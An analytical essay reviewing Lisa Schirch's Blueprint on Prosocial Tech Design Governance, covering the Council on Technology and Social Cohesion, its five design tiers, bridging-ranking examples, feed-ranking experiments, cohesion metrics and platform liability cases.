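# Lisa Schirch and the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance

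## Lisa Schirch, the Council and the case for regulating design

The *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance* is a policy report by Lisa Schirch, a peace scholar at the University of Notre Dame. She published it in May 2025 with the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, a coalition of peacebuilders and technologists that she co-chairs. Most social media laws require companies to remove illegal or harmful posts quickly. Schirch wants governments to pay more attention to how companies design their platforms, including what a feed puts first, how far a message can travel, and which buttons appear under a post. Her recommendations cover design itself (in five tiers, starting from a minimum code), independent research into platforms, and the market forces behind them.

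Schirch came to technology through peace work. She grew up in the Mennonite church in Ohio, worked in a camp for Nicaraguan refugees as a student, and was helping to design a peace process in Afghanistan when she decided in 2021 to move to Notre Dame, according to a University of Notre Dame profile. That year she edited a book on social media, conflict and democracy, and wrote *Tech Ethics*, an article that draws on Anabaptist and peacebuilding ethics to suggest how to anticipate harm when designing technology. At Notre Dame she directs the Peacetech and Polarization Lab, whose projects include online consultations with Afghans now spread across the world. She also directs a programme on social media, technology and peacebuilding at the Toda Peace Institute, a research body in Tokyo.

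The Toda programme paid for the year of research behind the Council's launch, including interviews with nearly 60 people in technology companies and civil society groups. Schirch's article in the *Yale Journal of Law and the Humanities* is part of the same effort. In a four-page summary, *The Case for Designing Tech for Social Cohesion* (2023), she describes three ways of thinking about polarization online. Company safety teams tended to blame users and to see the platform as a mirror of society. Critics blamed features and algorithms tuned for engagement, and wanted governments to regulate them. Schirch proposed designing products for cohesion from the start, as a complement to moderation and regulation. However, some company staff in her research said they had tried to optimise for social cohesion, that it hadn't worked, and that they were sticking with moderation.

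Schirch takes her definition of social cohesion from Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation. It has three dimensions: individual agency, trust within and between groups, and trust between the public and its institutions. In *Discourse Correction*, an essay for Notre Dame's magazine, she writes that people with civic agency believe they can shape the policies that affect them, and that they stop voting when they lose that belief. When trust between groups fails, people no longer think they can coexist. When trust in institutions fails, they turn against their government, newspapers, universities and churches. One dimension can strengthen while another weakens. For example, a protest movement that organises online may raise its members' sense of agency while lowering their trust in the state.

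### The Council

Schirch's accounts of the Council's origin don't quite agree. In the Blueprint she traces the idea to a podcast episode, the Center for Humane Technology's *Come Together Right Now* (2021), released on 1 April with Shamil Idriss, the head of Search for Common Ground, as its guest. But in *A Roadmap for Collaboration on Technology and Social Cohesion* (2023) she dates the Council's working group to 2020. Perhaps the podcast gave direction to people who were already meeting. The working group included the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against attention-driven products, Search for Common Ground, Toda, Notre Dame, the Alliance for Peacebuilding and two groups that work across political divides, Braver Angels and More in Common.

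The Council launched with a conference in San Francisco on 23–25 February 2023. A week earlier, in *The Promise of Designing Tech for Social Cohesion*, Schirch, Idriss and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, had called moderation and regulation necessary but insufficient, and put most of their hope in better products. By December the emphasis had moved towards government. In *Toward Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (2023), the Council's three co-chairs announced a year of workshops and a blueprint for policymakers and funders. The co-chairs were Schirch, Lena Slachmuijlder of Search for Common Ground, and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who runs the Neely Center, an ethics centre at the University of Southern California.

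The membership changed too. Schirch's 2025 list of founding members includes the Neely Center, the Integrity Institute, New_Public, Build Up and the Prosocial Design Network, all of which work on the design or effects of platforms. Braver Angels and More in Common are not on it. Schirch uses "founding" loosely, since she also lists GoodBot and Exygy, whose partnership she dates to 2024 elsewhere in the Blueprint.

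### Moderating content and governing design

Suppose a false rumour about a kidnapping is spreading on a messaging app. Under content moderation, a moderator decides that the rumour is false and deletes it, then has to find every copy and reworded version. Under design governance, a law or standard leads the company to stop users from forwarding any message to more than a handful of chats at once. This slows the rumour without anyone having to decide what is true, though it also slows harmless messages such as recipes and wedding photographs.

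Existing laws regulate both content and design. The co-chairs cite Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which gave large platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts and set fines of up to 50 million euros. They contrast it with Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which led platforms to limit contact from strangers. They also concede that governments' approach to design so far, making companies assess their own design risks, has not worked especially well. Schirch does not propose abolishing moderation, and *The case for prosocial tech design governance* (Schirch, 2025) describes design governance as "complementary but distinct".

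Her argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The design of a platform steers what people do there.
2. Companies that live on advertising have reason to choose harmful designs.
3. Those designs cause much of the harm that people blame on bad users.
4. Governments can change the designs without judging individual posts.

Design steers behaviour. A platform's features, or affordances, allow some actions and rule out others, and its defaults and rankings nudge people towards some of the actions it allows. For example, users in an argument can't mark a point of agreement if there is no button for it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides good experimental evidence. The researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who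 had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Those who moved also shifted to the right in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Moving people off the algorithm did not reverse these effects, probably because they kept following the accounts it had introduced them to.

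The claim about commercial incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is less clear. Advertisers pay for attention, so companies measure clicks and time spent, and build features such as endless scrolling that raise both. In the same experiment, posts in X's algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Political activists appeared about 27 per cent more often, and news organisations 58 per cent less often. But the company staff Schirch interviewed disagreed about motive. Some said the profit model was behind every design decision, while others said they had never heard a colleague object to a safety change because it might cost money.

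### Do platforms cause polarization?

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, on which Schirch's wording has become stronger. In 2023 she wrote that technology amplified social and political division but was not its origin. In the Blueprint she says that digital harms "stem from deliberate design choices that prioritize profit".

Tim Bernard, a technology policy analyst who attended the San Francisco conference, complained in *Can Tech Promote Social Cohesion?* (2023) that the speakers said little about how much of the division social media was responsible for, or about the inconclusive research on the question. His description of the evidence was fair. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, cited reviews which found that social media use is correlated with polarization, and also with political knowledge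 and participation. Correlations like these can't show whether social media use is the cause or the effect.

Iyer had answered at the conference that platforms can have a duty to fix problems related to them even if we don't know what share of the blame is theirs. This seems right, since a landlord who did not start a fire can still have a duty to fit alarms. But the alarms have to work, so we would still need to know whether the proposed remedies do. His answer also does little to support the taxes and liability that Schirch proposes later in the Blueprint, because under those a company would pay according to the harm it had done.

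The best test of a remedy so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. Some kept the platform's normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives. These variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, swapped in political posts likely to interest both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them, or added news from a balanced set of outlets. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election.

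Across the five alternatives combined, affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This was partly because participants warmed to the other party and partly because they cooled on their own. The broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change reverses about two and a half years of widening. Even so, few people would notice a change of this size in a neighbour.

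General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences online. Only two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarization on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which complicates the claim that harmful design is profitable.

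Schirch co-authored this paper with Jonathan Stray, Julia Kamin and others, and she thanks both Stray and Kamin in the Blueprint for their contributions. But the team fixed its main outcomes and method of analysis in advance, which leaves less room to read the results as they might have hoped. An earlier, shorter experiment found an effect in the same direction. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users of X saw over ten days, which moved the same measure by about two degrees.

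Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization from switching X's algorithm on or off in 2023: people who saw the algorithmic feed were no more hostile to the other party than people who saw a chronological one. This need not conflict with the result above, because the platforms, dates and methods differ. The result above also comes from a different comparison, between the platforms' ordinary rankings and a feed that researchers had built to be less divisive. The ordinary rankings left people slightly more hostile than that feed did. This supports Iyer's modest claim that redesign can help, but it is much weaker evidence for the Blueprint's claim about where the harm comes from.

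Such experiments may well understate the effect, because they change one person's feed but not the behavior of that person's friends or of the politicians and journalists who write for the feed. In the Integrity Institute's essay *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the author guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what earlier experiments on Facebook measured, but concludes from other evidence that social media has probably not been a huge contributor. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns rich countries. Most research comes from the United States and Western Europe, as Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) observe in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, while many of the Council's members work in places with weaker institutions and more recent wars. The Blueprint's table of harms also includes fraud, child abuse material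 and the sale of illegal goods, and an experiment on how people feel about political parties can't settle how much design contributes to those.

### Can rules on design avoid judging posts?

A forwarding limit, a privacy default or an off switch for autoplay clearly requires no judgment about any particular post. Ranking is harder to separate from content. In the more successful of the two re-ordering schemes that Stray and colleagues tried, software scored each post for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, insult and moral outrage, and moved it up or down accordingly. The scheme deleted no posts, but it still ranked them by their content.

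Bernard raised a version of this worry with Iyer in San Francisco, saying that the American civil rights movement was polarizing in its day and that a system built to find common ground might have buried it. Iyer replied that engineers can adjust how many supporters such a system looks for on each side, or have it look for divides other than left and right, and that no ranking is neutral anyway. Both points are true, but someone still has to choose the values, and if a law requires the ranking, the state is partly making that choice. Schirch warns in the Blueprint that demoting harmful content can become soft censorship, especially where democratic institutions are weak.

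### How the Council consulted

The University of Notre Dame presented the Blueprint as the product of a dozen workshops with more than 450 experts. Schirch counts 12 workshops in the executive summary and 8 in the methods section, both with over 450 people. Her list of events has twelve entries, but four are not really workshops: a peacebuilding conference in Nairobi where Council members spoke, a round of meetings with congressional offices and the Federal Trade Commission, a panel at Notre Dame's law school, and a session at the Democracy Exchange in Toronto. The smaller number probably comes from the other eight. The headcounts are harder to reconcile. The eight events add up to 391 people, 150 of them at one symposium in Washington, and including the Nairobi conference would bring the total to 641.

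Schirch also writes that each workshop revised drafts of the Blueprint. That can't be right, because five of the eight workshops had already happened when a meeting in Brussels reviewed the first draft in October 2024. Only the entries for Brussels, Florence and Waterloo, Ontario, mention participants working on a draft, and those three meetings had 69 people in total. Schirch does not explain how the organisers chose participants or what the participants disagreed about.

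Still, the consultation was worth doing, because venture capitalists know what they would fund, and people who have run dialogues in divided countries know which features get in their way. Their advice can show that a proposal addresses problems practitioners recognise and is not obviously unworkable, but not that a redesigned feed makes anyone less hostile. On that question, the experiment by Stray and colleagues is better evidence than the advice of any number of experts, because it kept 2,729 people on the ordinary rankings as a control group.

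## The five tiers of prosocial design

Schirch sorts design changes into five tiers and compares them to building codes. Every house must meet basic safety rules, hospitals must meet stricter ones, and some developers voluntarily earn a green certification such as LEED.

| Tier | Example of a feature | Effect on advertising, according to Schirch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum standards | A switch that turns off autoplay | Leaves the profit model as it is |
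| 2. Low-barrier designs | A prompt to reconsider an insulting comment | Leaves the profit model as it is |
| 3. Recommender systems | A feed that favours posts both sides approve of | May reduce the engagement that advertising depends on |
| 4. Platforms for deliberation | Software that finds proposals opposing groups both support | Relies on public and private funding instead |
| 5. Middleware | A feed that the user picks from an outside company | Not stated |

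A platform doesn't have to adopt the tiers in order. It could use Tiers 1 and 5, for example, and skip the others. Schirch calls the scheme a prototype, and the boundaries between tiers are rough.

### The Neely Design Code

For Tier 1, Schirch's starting point is the Neely Design Code. Under its nine standards, platforms would:

- let users say what they do and don't want to see, and respect this even when their clicks suggest otherwise
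- rank posts by quality as users judge it, in place of viewing time, comments and shares
- give wide public reach first to accounts that a variety of users know and trust
- let users turn off features that increase usage, such as infinite scroll, and turn them off by default for minors
- limit how many people a new account can contact or influence
- make information private by default for minors, and wherever many users expect privacy
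- ban the public distribution of sexual images of people who have not given permission
- offer parental controls that work across a child's device
- publish the results of product experiments that bear on society.

The Neely Center presents the code as a minimum that a broad group can agree on and takes no position on whether governments should impose it, whereas Schirch wants governments to impose minimum standards. The Center also describes the code as "content agnostic". Most of it is, but enforcing the ban on sexual images requires someone to decide whether an image is explicit and whether the person in it consented.

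The Neely code is in tension with Schirch's description of Tier 1, which she says works "without altering the underlying profit model". The code would replace optimization for engagement, and engagement is what an advertising platform sells. It would also change how feeds rank posts, which is supposed to belong to Tier 3. A company could still sell advertisements beside a feed ranked for quality, so the profit model would survive in that sense, but the company might earn less. Stray and colleagues measured mixed changes in time spent, which suggests that the loss might be small, but they did not test the Neely code or measure revenue.

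### Prompts, buttons and friction

Tier 2 consists of small additions to a platform's interface. A "Respect" button lets users acknowledge an opposing view without endorsing it. Schirch also includes forwarding limits in this tier as a form of friction, a deliberate obstacle to acting quickly.

OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers such as AOL and Newsweek, tested a prompt of this kind in 2020. When its software judged a comment offensive, the user got one chance to change it before submitting it. In *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions*, Simon reports results from over 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. After a warning, 34 per cent of users edited their comment, 36 per cent posted it unchanged, 12 per cent gave up, and 18 per cent tried posting it again. Of those who edited, 54 per cent made an acceptable change, so about 18 per cent of all warnings led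 to an acceptable edit.

"Acceptable" is a low standard, because it includes comments that the software sent to a human moderator instead of rejecting. One user replaced a string of obscenities with a remark that the target was headed to hell. Others put spaces between the letters of a swear word. OpenWeb was also studying its own product. Schirch quotes its headline figure, a 12.5 per cent rise in civil comments, but the approval rate among users who received warnings was only 2 to 4 per cent higher than in the control group.

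Some earlier evidence on prompts is stronger. Schirch cites a meta-analysis of 20 experiments with about 26,000 participants, in which Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that prompts to think about accuracy significantly reduced the sharing of misinformation. She also cites an experiment by Valerio Capraro and Tatiana Celadin in which adding such a prompt to the share button cut people's willingness to share fake news by over a quarter.

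But *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) found that none of seven messages significantly changed how much people engaged with hate speech and other harmful posts. The study tested the messages on 4,081 people using an imitation newsfeed. Some messages described how most people behave, while others encouraged empathy, deliberation or calm. They may have failed partly because participants saw them on entering the platform rather than at the moment of sharing.

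Schirch's example from Reddit needs correcting. She writes that Go Vocal, a civic technology company formerly called CitizenLab, ran experiments there that nudged users to "Remember the human". Her footnote cites the 2019 journal version of an experiment that Matias had described in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016). Matias worked with the volunteer moderators of r/science, a forum with 13.5 million subscribers. The message they posted, which Pacific Standard prints in *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, listed what moderators would remove and said that they encouraged respectful discussion. It did not include the words "Remember the human". *CivilServant* (2025), by the Citizens and Technology Lab (CAT Lab) at Cornell University, lists the experiment among the projects that ran on the CivilServant software.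 Schirch has probably confused CitizenLab with the Citizens and Technology Lab.

The experiment is good evidence because it took place on a live forum. Over 29 days, the message appeared on some of 2,190 discussions and not on others. It raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points, from a base of 52.5 per cent, and the number of newcomers' comments by 70 per cent. On those averages, 100 comments with about 48 removals would become 170 comments with about 66 removals, so moderators would have more to remove even though a larger share of comments would follow the rules. Matias also points out that the data can't be used to tell whether people behaved better or whether better-behaved people joined in.

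### How a bridging algorithm ranks two posts

Tier 3 concerns the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. Schirch lists eleven kinds, including filters that demote abuse and feeds that favour local news. Of these, the bridging algorithm is closest to the Council's purpose.

Suppose a platform shows two posts to 200 people, 100 from each of two political groups that usually disagree. Post A accuses a politician from the second group of taking bribes. Post B reports that a local clinic is reopening. The numbers below are invented.

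| | Post A (bribery) | Post B (clinic) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from group 1 | 90 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Approvals from group 2 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Comments and shares | 100 | 30 |
| Engagement score | 210 | 135 |
| Bridging score | 0.18 | 0.275 |

1. A simple engagement ranking adds up every reaction. Post A gets 90 + 20 + 100 = 210 and Post B gets 55 + 50 + 30 = 135, so Post A goes first. A furious comment counts as much as a friendly one.
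2. A bridging algorithm works out the approval rate in each group separately. The rates are 0.90 and 0.20 for Post A, and 0.55 and 0.50 for Post B.
3. It then multiplies the two rates. Post A scores 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and Post B scores 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275, so Post B goes first.

Because the scores are multiplied, enthusiasm in one group can't make up for hostility in the other. Post A would win a simple vote, by 110 approvals to 105, but it loses under this formula. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) lists the product formula as one way to build a bridging ranking. Another way is to score each post by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, which would give Post A 0.20 and Post B 0.50.

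X uses a more complicated version for Community Notes, the short corrections users write for other people's posts. The software infers from earlier ratings which users usually disagree, and publishes a note only if people on both sides find it helpful. Until March 2022, a majority was enough. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied how raters behaved around the change and conclude that the new algorithm reduced polarization. Raters saw a banner announcing the change, so they knew that a note now needed support from people with different points of view.

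### Experiments on ranking

Bridging did less well in the field experiment by Stray and colleagues. The version closest to the example above replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. Another version only promoted constructive wording. Neither was one of the two rankings that worked individually, although both estimated effects were in the intended direction.

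Promoting constructive wording and demoting hostile wording together reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, about the same as adding news (0.044). Demotion may account for most of this reduction, but the difference between promoting alone and doing both was not itself significant. Adding news significantly worsened users' reported experiences, but the combined version did not. Bridging based on real votes might still work, because this experiment relied on software predictions of what average partisans would like, and fewer than 1,500 people saw each version.

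Piccardi and colleagues provide better evidence for demotion. A language model scored political posts on X for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The researchers pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one set of participants, cutting exposure by 91 per cent. These participants warmed towards the other party by about two degrees, while a separate set who were shown more of the flagged posts cooled by a similar amount. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reshares or time spent. Participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

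Simulation results are less encouraging. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users, each simulated by a language model with a background drawn from an American election survey. They could post, repost and follow one another. The users soon split into partisan camps, and about a tenth of them held at least three quarters of all followers. The researchers then tested six remedies in deliberately extreme form. Ranking posts by empathy and reasoning modestly increased ties across party lines and weakened the link between partisanship and popularity, but it also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but strengthened the advantage of extreme users.

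Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble may lie in how networks grow through emotional sharing, and not mainly in algorithms. They say that it appeared even without a recommendation algorithm, which is not quite right, because half of each user's basic feed consisted of popular posts from strangers. But the partisan camps persisted when they removed those posts. If the same is true of people, Tier 3 would treat only part of the problem. However, the simulation used language models instead of people, and it did not measure whether users felt warmer towards the other side, which is the outcome that improved in the field.

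Simulations may be more useful for choosing what to test next. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes one with 13,835 simulated users, in which moving news up the feed raised engagement with it more than adding news did. The effects of adding news were in the same direction as those in a comparable study of people.

Some of this work will be harder to repeat because Perspective, a Google service that scores the tone of comments, closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenWeb, Stray and colleagues, and Larooij and Törnberg all used it, and Schirch recommends it for Tiers 2 and 3. Other language models can score comments similarly, but a design standard that named Perspective would already need rewriting.

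### Deliberation and middleware

Tier 4 platforms exist to help the public make decisions. Suppose a city uses Pol.is, one of the best-known examples, to ask residents about closing a street to cars. Residents write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who voted alike, perhaps into drivers and cyclists, and picks out statements that both groups support, such as keeping the street open for morning deliveries. Participants can respond by adding new statements, whereas in an ordinary poll the organisers fix the questions beforehand.

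People have used similar methods on much harder subjects. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ranked statements by how much agreement they drew across groups. But peacebuilders have already chosen to look for common ground. As Bernard observed in San Francisco, people who join such efforts tend to be self-selected, and it is unclear how many others would take part in their leisure time.

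Middleware, in Tier 5, would let users choose who curates their feed. A user could keep an account on a large platform but have an outside company rank the posts, for example by putting verified news first. Bluesky, a smaller network, already lets users pick feeds that other people have built. On the dominant platforms, this would require open connections for outside software and a way for users to transfer their data, and Schirch wants laws to guarantee both. Middleware is not prosocial in itself, however, because a user who enjoys outrage could pick a feed that supplies more of it.

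### Divisive causes and benevolent manipulation

Even if the bribery accusation in Post A is true, the bridging algorithm ranks it below the clinic post because the politician's supporters don't want to hear it. This is a version of Bernard's worry about the civil rights movement. The same problem arises in fact-checking. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false.

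Iyer replied that engineers can calibrate a bridging algorithm and that no ranking is neutral. The invented numbers show how much calibration can change a ranking. If the same 200 people are grouped by age instead of politics, Post A's 110 approvals might divide evenly, 55 from the young and 55 from the old, while Post B's divide 53 to 52. Post A would then score 0.30 and Post B 0.28, so the accusation would rank first. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) makes the same point about real systems, where the choice of groups has a large effect on what people see and designers usually choose left and right.

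So calibration can rescue a divisive cause only if whoever chooses the groups wants it to. It also offers little to a minority too small to count as a group. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that bridging methods typically lack theoretical guarantees of fair representation. It may be better not to rely on bridging alone. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feed that also rewards "balancing" posts, which represent the different parts of a community fairly. This fits the original idea well, because Ovadya and Thorburn wanted bridging systems to make room for productive conflict as well as cooperation (*Bridging Systems*, 2023).

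The other objection is about consent. Bernard reports that Colin Rule, who designed eBay's system for settling disputes, got a laugh at the conference by suggesting the phrase "benevolent manipulation" for this kind of work. Schirch and Iyer correctly answer that every design steers people somewhere, but people may still object to being steered in secret. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X. Unlike ordinary users of a redesigned platform, they had agreed to take part in a study.

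Giving users a choice is a better defence of prosocial design than arguing that no design is neutral. The Neely code would let users state preferences that override the platform's guesses about what they want, and middleware would let them replace the platform's ranking. But the people most attached to hostile content may be the first to opt out.

### Certification

To encourage companies to adopt the tiers, Schirch proposes that an independent nonprofit audit platforms and award a designation for each tier they meet. Public money or industry fees would pay for the program. Designers could also earn professional recognition. A certified platform might qualify for public funding or tax relief, reassure investors, and face fewer lawsuits or lighter penalties.

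Schirch recognizes the risk of ethics-washing, in which a company uses a prosocial label to improve its brand or avoid stricter regulation while changing very little. She associates this risk mainly with uncertified labels, but an auditor that depends on industry fees has a reason to please the companies it certifies. And because a platform can adopt tiers separately, a company could advertise a Tier 2 badge for its reaction buttons while its feed still promoted outrage. Requiring Tier 1 before any other badge would prevent much of this, and would fit Schirch's view that minimum standards should be compulsory.

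The auditor would also have to choose between checking a platform's features and checking their effects. Features are much easier to check. But a platform could have passed a check of its features by installing any of the seven messages that Celadin and colleagues tested, without making its users any less likely to engage with hate speech.

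## Measuring platforms and changing their incentives

Companies would often ignore the five tiers if they could do so without consequence, so Schirch's other six recommendations are meant to give them a reason to adopt the tiers. Audits and legal protection would let researchers collect the data needed to measure whether a platform builds trust or erodes it. Governments and investors could then reward or charge platforms accordingly. Competition law and public funding would help alternative platforms survive.

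| Recommendation | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Legislators | Make platforms open their algorithms, interfaces and privacy practices to independent auditors |
| Safe harbour | Legislators and companies | Protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans |
| Data standard | Researchers and companies | Agree on measures of social cohesion and build them into platforms |
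| Product liability | Legislators and regulators | Make large platforms pay for harm through damages, insurance, fees or taxes |
| Competition law | Competition authorities | Guarantee smaller companies access to infrastructure, and break up some dominant ones |
| Funding | Governments, foundations and investors | Pay for platforms that don't live on advertising |

### Access for auditors and researchers

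Schirch compares platform auditors to financial auditors, who check a company's accounts regularly and in a standard form. Outsiders now rely mostly on surveys and on scraping, the automatic collection of posts from a website. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track misinformation. Researchers who scrape without permission risk being sued or threatened with prosecution under American computer crime law.

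A safe harbour would remove much of this risk by preventing companies from suing public-interest researchers, or accusing them of a crime, for using software to collect public-facing information, as long as the researchers protected users' privacy. Schirch wants similar protection for people who test AI systems, because companies' terms of service often forbid probing for weaknesses. Under her proposal, companies would rewrite those terms to allow good-faith testing and extend bug bounties, the rewards they pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, to cover deceptive interfaces and problems such as bias in AI models.

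The protection would cover accredited researchers. Schirch concedes that existing accreditation systems are easier for universities in the Global North to use, which is awkward for a coalition with many members who work outside it.

### Metrics for social cohesion

Schirch thinks of metrics as price signals. Investors can't easily see whether a platform builds trust, but they can see how many people use it each day, so they pay for daily use. She proposes measures for each of the three dimensions of social cohesion. Platforms would mostly collect the data automatically, because surveys are slow and expensive.

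Schirch draws on the Peace Data Standard, developed by Margarita Quihuis and Mark Nelson of the Stanford Peace Innovation Lab, which treats peace as helpful behavior between groups and not just as the absence of conflict. The standard calls for data on which groups people belong to, how they behave towards one another and how this changes over time, plus metadata about the records. But a platform can't tell that a reply crossed an ethnic or religious line unless it knows or guesses both people's ethnicity or religion. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, she wants prosocial platforms to collect as little data as possible.

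One of Schirch's metrics for individual agency is the share of users who post, comment or take part in votes on how the platform is run. Apart from the voting, this looks much like the engagement metrics she wants to replace, and a furious argument would raise it. Another is the share of users who say they feel part of a community on the platform. This is closer to what matters, although members of an extremist forum might score very highly.

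To measure trust between groups, Schirch suggests counting how often people interact across identity lines. Suppose a platform serves two religious communities and changes its design to discourage insults. The numbers below are invented.

| Replies in one week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies to someone in the other community | 300 | 200 |
| Insults among those | 240 | 60 |
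| Civil replies among those | 60 | 140 |
| Cross-group interaction rate | 30% | 20% |
| Civil cross-group rate | 6% | 14% |

Insults fall by three quarters and civil replies more than double, but the cross-group interaction rate falls by a third. An investor who relied on that rate would wrongly conclude that the new design had driven the communities apart. The rate of civil replies shows the improvement, but calculating it requires a person or software to judge which replies are insults.

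To measure public trust, Schirch suggests using AI to analyse how people talk about their government, and counting words such as "fair", "transparent" and "corrupt" in user feedback. If officials steal from a hospital's budget and the public finds out, sentiment should fall, because people have learned something true about their officials. If a regulator treats a higher score as better, the platform gets a lower rating for carrying the news, while a government that jails its critics may see the score improve. But a petition against the officials would raise the civic engagement rate, another of her metrics for public trust.

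Researchers who know a country well could still learn from such scores. A tax office would find them much harder to use.

### Build Up's measurements in Kenya

Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation and Council member, has tried a more careful measure. For *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* (2025), it recruited about 5,000 Kenyans through advertisements on five platforms. They answered a survey and then logged in through an app, which copied the first 100 posts in each participant's feed and up to 100 comments on each post.

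*Polarization Footprint Method* (Puig Larrauri, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how at least three trained annotators read each of 9,773 randomly chosen posts and comments. They looked for language that stereotypes, dehumanizes or blames a group, treats a person as merely an example of a group, or calls for violence. When the annotators were tied, the post or comment received the milder label.

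By this measure, 3.83 per cent of the material on X was polarizing, compared with between 0.36 and 0.62 per cent on the other four platforms. Most threads that contained such language had no reply challenging it, with the share ranging from 66 per cent on YouTube to 83 per cent on X. X also did worst on a third measure, of how separate users' feeds had become.

Ashoka's *The Polarization Footprint* reports that an average Kenyan spends up to 21 minutes a day reading polarizing content. Nobody timed this. Build Up took a separate survey by the polling company GeoPoll, in which 55 per cent of Kenyans spent three to nine hours a day on social media, and multiplied the top of that range by the figure for X:

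0.0383 × 540 minutes ≈ 21 minutes

The figure applies to someone who spends nine hours a day on social media, all of it on X. Three hours on X would give 7 minutes, and nine hours on Facebook would give about 3 minutes. Build Up considers its estimates conservative, partly because people probably linger on hostile posts. But the 3.83 per cent covers comments as well as posts, and the method's designers expect more hostility in comments, so someone who never opens the replies would probably see less hostility.

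The overall ranking is less reliable than the result for X. Puig Larrauri and colleagues rank the platforms on each of the three measures and add up the ranks, which puts Facebook first (least polarizing), followed by Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. On polarizing language, Facebook scored 0.52 per cent and TikTok 0.53. That difference of 0.01 percentage points counts for one rank, the same as the gap between YouTube's 0.62 and X's 3.83. If Facebook and TikTok had swapped scores on this measure, they would have tied with Instagram for first place. The annotators also read only text, so a hateful TikTok video with a bland description counted as harmless.

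The survey results did not match the ranking either. Facebook ranked best when judged by its feeds, but Facebook and X users reported more hostility towards other groups than users of the other platforms did. Build Up acknowledges the mismatch and plans to investigate it.

The study also can't show how much of the hostility comes from design and how much from what Kenyans were writing anyway, because it measured what appeared in people's feeds without comparing them with a chronological feed or any other ranking. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues gives some reason to think that exposure matters, but it took place in the United States.

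A safe harbour limited to public information might not have covered this study, because the app also collected posts that participants' friends had not made public. The participants had agreed to this, but their friends had not.

### Compensation for an injured person

Schirch groups compensation with taxes and insurance requirements under product liability, though they work quite differently. To get compensation, an injured person has to sue and prove that the company's conduct caused the injury. A tax or an insurance requirement makes the company pay for harm to society without any individual having to prove anything.

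The American verdicts of 2026 support compensation. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because an American law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

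In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too.

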